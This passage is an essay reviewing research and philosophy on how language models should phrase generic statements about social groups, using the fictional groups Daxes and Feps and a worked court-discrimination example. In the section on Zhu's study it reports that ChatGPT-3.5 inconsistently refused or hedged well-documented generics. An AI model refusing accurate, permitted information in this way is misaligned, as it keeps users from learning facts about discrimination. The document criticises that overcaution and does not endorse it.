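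The experiment measured which replies people prefer, not whether a reply changes anyone's mind. The reply "Lots of people cheat" also corrects only part of the stereotype. It lowers cue validity, because cheating no longer distinguishes Daxes from others, but it doesn't lower the estimated prevalence of cheating among Daxes. A reader who thinks that 60 percent of Daxes and 10 percent of Feps cheat could accept the reply by raising the estimate for Feps to 60 percent, and would trust Daxes no more than before.

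Other research on such replies has a similar limitation. Fraser, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT generate replies to stereotypes and assessed their expected effectiveness. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026) names Mun and colleagues (2023) among the few others who have studied strategies for answering implied stereotypes. It also cites psychological studies in which counterexamples did help to challenge stereotypes, so the crowdworkers' low opinion of exceptions doesn't settle whether they work.

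Damo and colleagues tested whether a model writes better replies to hateful messages when its prompt describes the stereotype in detail. They call the method "scope-conditioned" because the prompt includes the stereotype's scope, or how far it generalizes. Native speakers of English, Spanish and Italian labelled 496 messages in each language. They recorded whether the hate was implicit, whether the message contained a stereotype, what kind of trait the stereotype attributed to the group, and its scope. The scope could be universal (no exceptions), majority (a claim about most members, or a generic) or essentialist (an inborn or fixed trait).

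Small open models then replied to the messages under four conditions. Three native speakers per language compared the replies that the best model, Ministral, wrote to 25 of the messages, and voted for the one they preferred:

| Preference votes | Message only | With the stereotype stated | With the labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 2 | 25 | 42 |
| Spanish | 3 | 8 | 31 | 33 |
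| Italian | 2 | 0 | 15 | 58 |

Stating the stereotype in the prompt didn't help much, but adding the labels did. When the prompt included both, raters' estimates of how effective the replies would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.37 to 4.40 in English, 3.08 to 4.21 in Spanish and 3.45 to 4.67 in Italian. The replies also became more specific. Without the labels, the model answered a message insulting women who want an abortion by writing about dignity and the right to choose. With the stereotype and the labels, it rejected the generalization and described the medical, social and economic circumstances that can lead to an abortion.

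The improvement can't be credited to the scope labels, because the prompts always included them along with the other labels. Longer replies may also have raised the scores, since "factuality" in this study means the number of specific facts in a reply, not whether they are true, and the cogency score partly counts arguments. The scope labels also put "Daxes cheat" and "most Daxes cheat" in the same category, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reply to a generic should differ from a reply to a claim about most members.

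A chatbot could also reply with a question. Wodak and colleagues suggest asking the speaker how likely a member of the group is to have the trait. Wodak and Leslie also suggest asking how common the trait is in another group, what explains the difference, and whether the cause is the group's nature or a historical accident. These questions make it harder for the speaker to switch between interpretations of the generic. Saul would ask for evidence, and would also challenge a needless mention of someone's race in a sentence that isn't generic. This advice is for conversations between people and would need testing before anyone built it into a chatbot.

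### A rule against generics

A developer could also forbid a model to write generics about groups. The philosophical case for such a rule begins with Sarah-Jane Leslie, who proposes that people use fewer generics and labels for racial, ethnic and religious groups so that fewer children grow up essentializing them. Wodak and colleagues add that even flattering generics can do harm. In one experiment, both boys and girls performed worse at a game and lost interest in it after hearing sentences such as "boys are good at this game."

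But they call a complete ban on generics about social groups crude, because "surgeons wear scrubs" is harmless and "friends don't let friends drive drunk" is useful. They also doubt that avoiding generics is enough, since people often remember quantified statements as generics. They say they don't know what the right policy is. Wodak and Leslie report that the philosophers Langton, Haslanger and Anderson are stricter about race and recommend insisting on explicit quantifiers.

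Saul replies that generics also describe injustice, and that campaigners need sentences such as "women are expected to want children" and "Muslims are profiled by airport security". She also finds a tension in Leslie's argument. Leslie says that the mind generalizes from a single shocking incident. In Leslie's example, many English explorers in Africa reported only particular events, but their readers still formed beliefs about Africans in general. If people form stereotypes this way, banning a type of sentence won't stop them. A ban could even make matters worse by discouraging conversation. Many well-meaning white parents already avoid mentioning race to their children, who then draw their own conclusions from segregated schools and neighbourhoods.

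The philosopher Katherine Ritchie goes further and argues that generics are the best means of describing structural violence and discrimination. Many generics are true only if there is a systematic pattern, so they convey that the cases aren't a coincidence. They also remain true despite exceptions, so one woman's promotion doesn't refute "women face discrimination at work". Saul is less confident about this advantage in practice, because people can easily dismiss a true generic by citing a single exception. Both can be right, since an exception can persuade people to reject a generic without making it false.

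The evidence conflicts on whether generics increase essentialism more than quantified statements do, so it doesn't justify banning all generics. A rule against generics that attribute bad character to a group is easier to justify, but a model couldn't apply it using grammar alone. "Daxes are dishonest" and "Daxes are underpaid" have the same form, so the model would have to judge what each sentence means.

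### A chatbot without a clear standard

Zhu (2026), in *How Should AI Talk About Us?*, reports that ChatGPT-3.5 handled generics about social groups inconsistently, hedging some and refusing others. These included well-documented patterns, such as "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at ..." Zhu argues that this inconsistency is ethically dubious, and that it can make answers less accurate and keep people from learning important facts about society.

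In this example, a chatbot might also reasonably add something, because the sentence doesn't specify the comparison. Women who walk alone at night might be more likely to be attacked than men who do so, or than women who walk with a friend, and these claims need different evidence. Specifying the comparison would tell the reader more than refusing to answer or writing a vague "some women".

Zhu evaluates four approaches to improving chatbots' use of generics and finds significant trade-offs in all of them. It is easy to see why simple rules fail:

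- **Refusing every generic about a group** would block prejudice, but it would also block descriptions of discrimination.
- **Hedging every generic in the same way** would make a well-documented pattern seem as doubtful as a rumour.
- **Accepting any generic that the statistics support** would preserve the facts, but as Haslanger objects, a true generic can still suggest that the group's nature is the cause.

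Zhu proposes permitting generics about social groups if the chatbot clarifies their scope and fungibility, that is, how far the pattern extends and whether it could change. She also proposes a "counterfactual dialogue" led by experts from several disciplines to improve how chatbots describe groups, and offers three strategies for putting it into practice. The argument is philosophical and the article reports no dataset, so it doesn't establish how often the chatbot hedged or refused, or whether readers would draw better conclusions from the clarified generics.

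*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) doesn't settle these points, but it extends the proposal by asking when knowledge about a group is warranted in a particular context and how a model should express variation within the group. Such knowledge may be warranted when a doctor asks which patients to screen but not when a shopkeeper asks which customers to watch, even if both questions concern the same group.

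ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, and no published study appears to have repeated Zhu's examination on current chatbots. The newer models that Abassy and colleagues tested were unusually unlikely to accept generics about people, but in *Generics in science communication*, ChatGPT-5 often preferred a bare generic for reporting a research result. Newer models may still be too cautious with some generics and not cautious enough with others.

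### One injustice in three wordings

Suppose that 60 Daxes and 60 Feps came to court as witnesses in one province last year. Judges turned away 18 of the Daxes and 3 of the Feps. The law lets judges turn away witnesses who own no land, and another law bars Daxes from owning any. A chatbot could describe the situation in at least three ways:

| Wording | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
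| **Generic:** Daxes face discrimination in court | There is a pattern of unfair treatment | How common it is, who is responsible and whether it could change |
| **Quantified:** Last year, judges turned away 30 percent of Dax witnesses | The size of the problem | The comparison with Feps and the cause |
| **Structural:** Judges can turn away witnesses who own no land, and Daxes may not own any | A cause and a possible remedy | How often judges do this and whether prejudice also plays a part |

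Of the three statements, only the generic describes the treatment as discrimination. It remains true when a judge hears a Dax witness, but it may leave a reader wondering what Daxes did to deserve such treatment. The quantified statement is easier to check, but its 30 percent means little without the 5 percent for Feps. The quantified statement also leaves out Daxes who never go to court because they expect the judge to turn them away. "Some Daxes face discrimination in court" would be worse, since it would be true even if judges treated only two Daxes unfairly.

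The structural explanation gives readers the best reason not to blame the Daxes, but it requires the most evidence. The figures show that judges turn away Daxes six times as often as Feps, but they don't show that the land law is the reason. If Fep witnesses without land usually get a hearing, the judges' attitudes must matter too. A structural explanation may also fail to persuade readers. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one slightly increased essentialism about real groups.

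Following Zhu's proposal, the chatbot could combine all three:

> Daxes face discrimination in court. Last year judges in one province turned away 18 of 60 Dax witnesses but only 3 of 60 Fep witnesses. The law lets judges reject witnesses who own no land, and Daxes are not allowed to own any. Parliament could repeal the law.

This version restores most of what the separate wordings lose, but it is 45 words long, compared with five for the generic. If someone asks another chatbot to shorten it, the chatbot may return only the first sentence.
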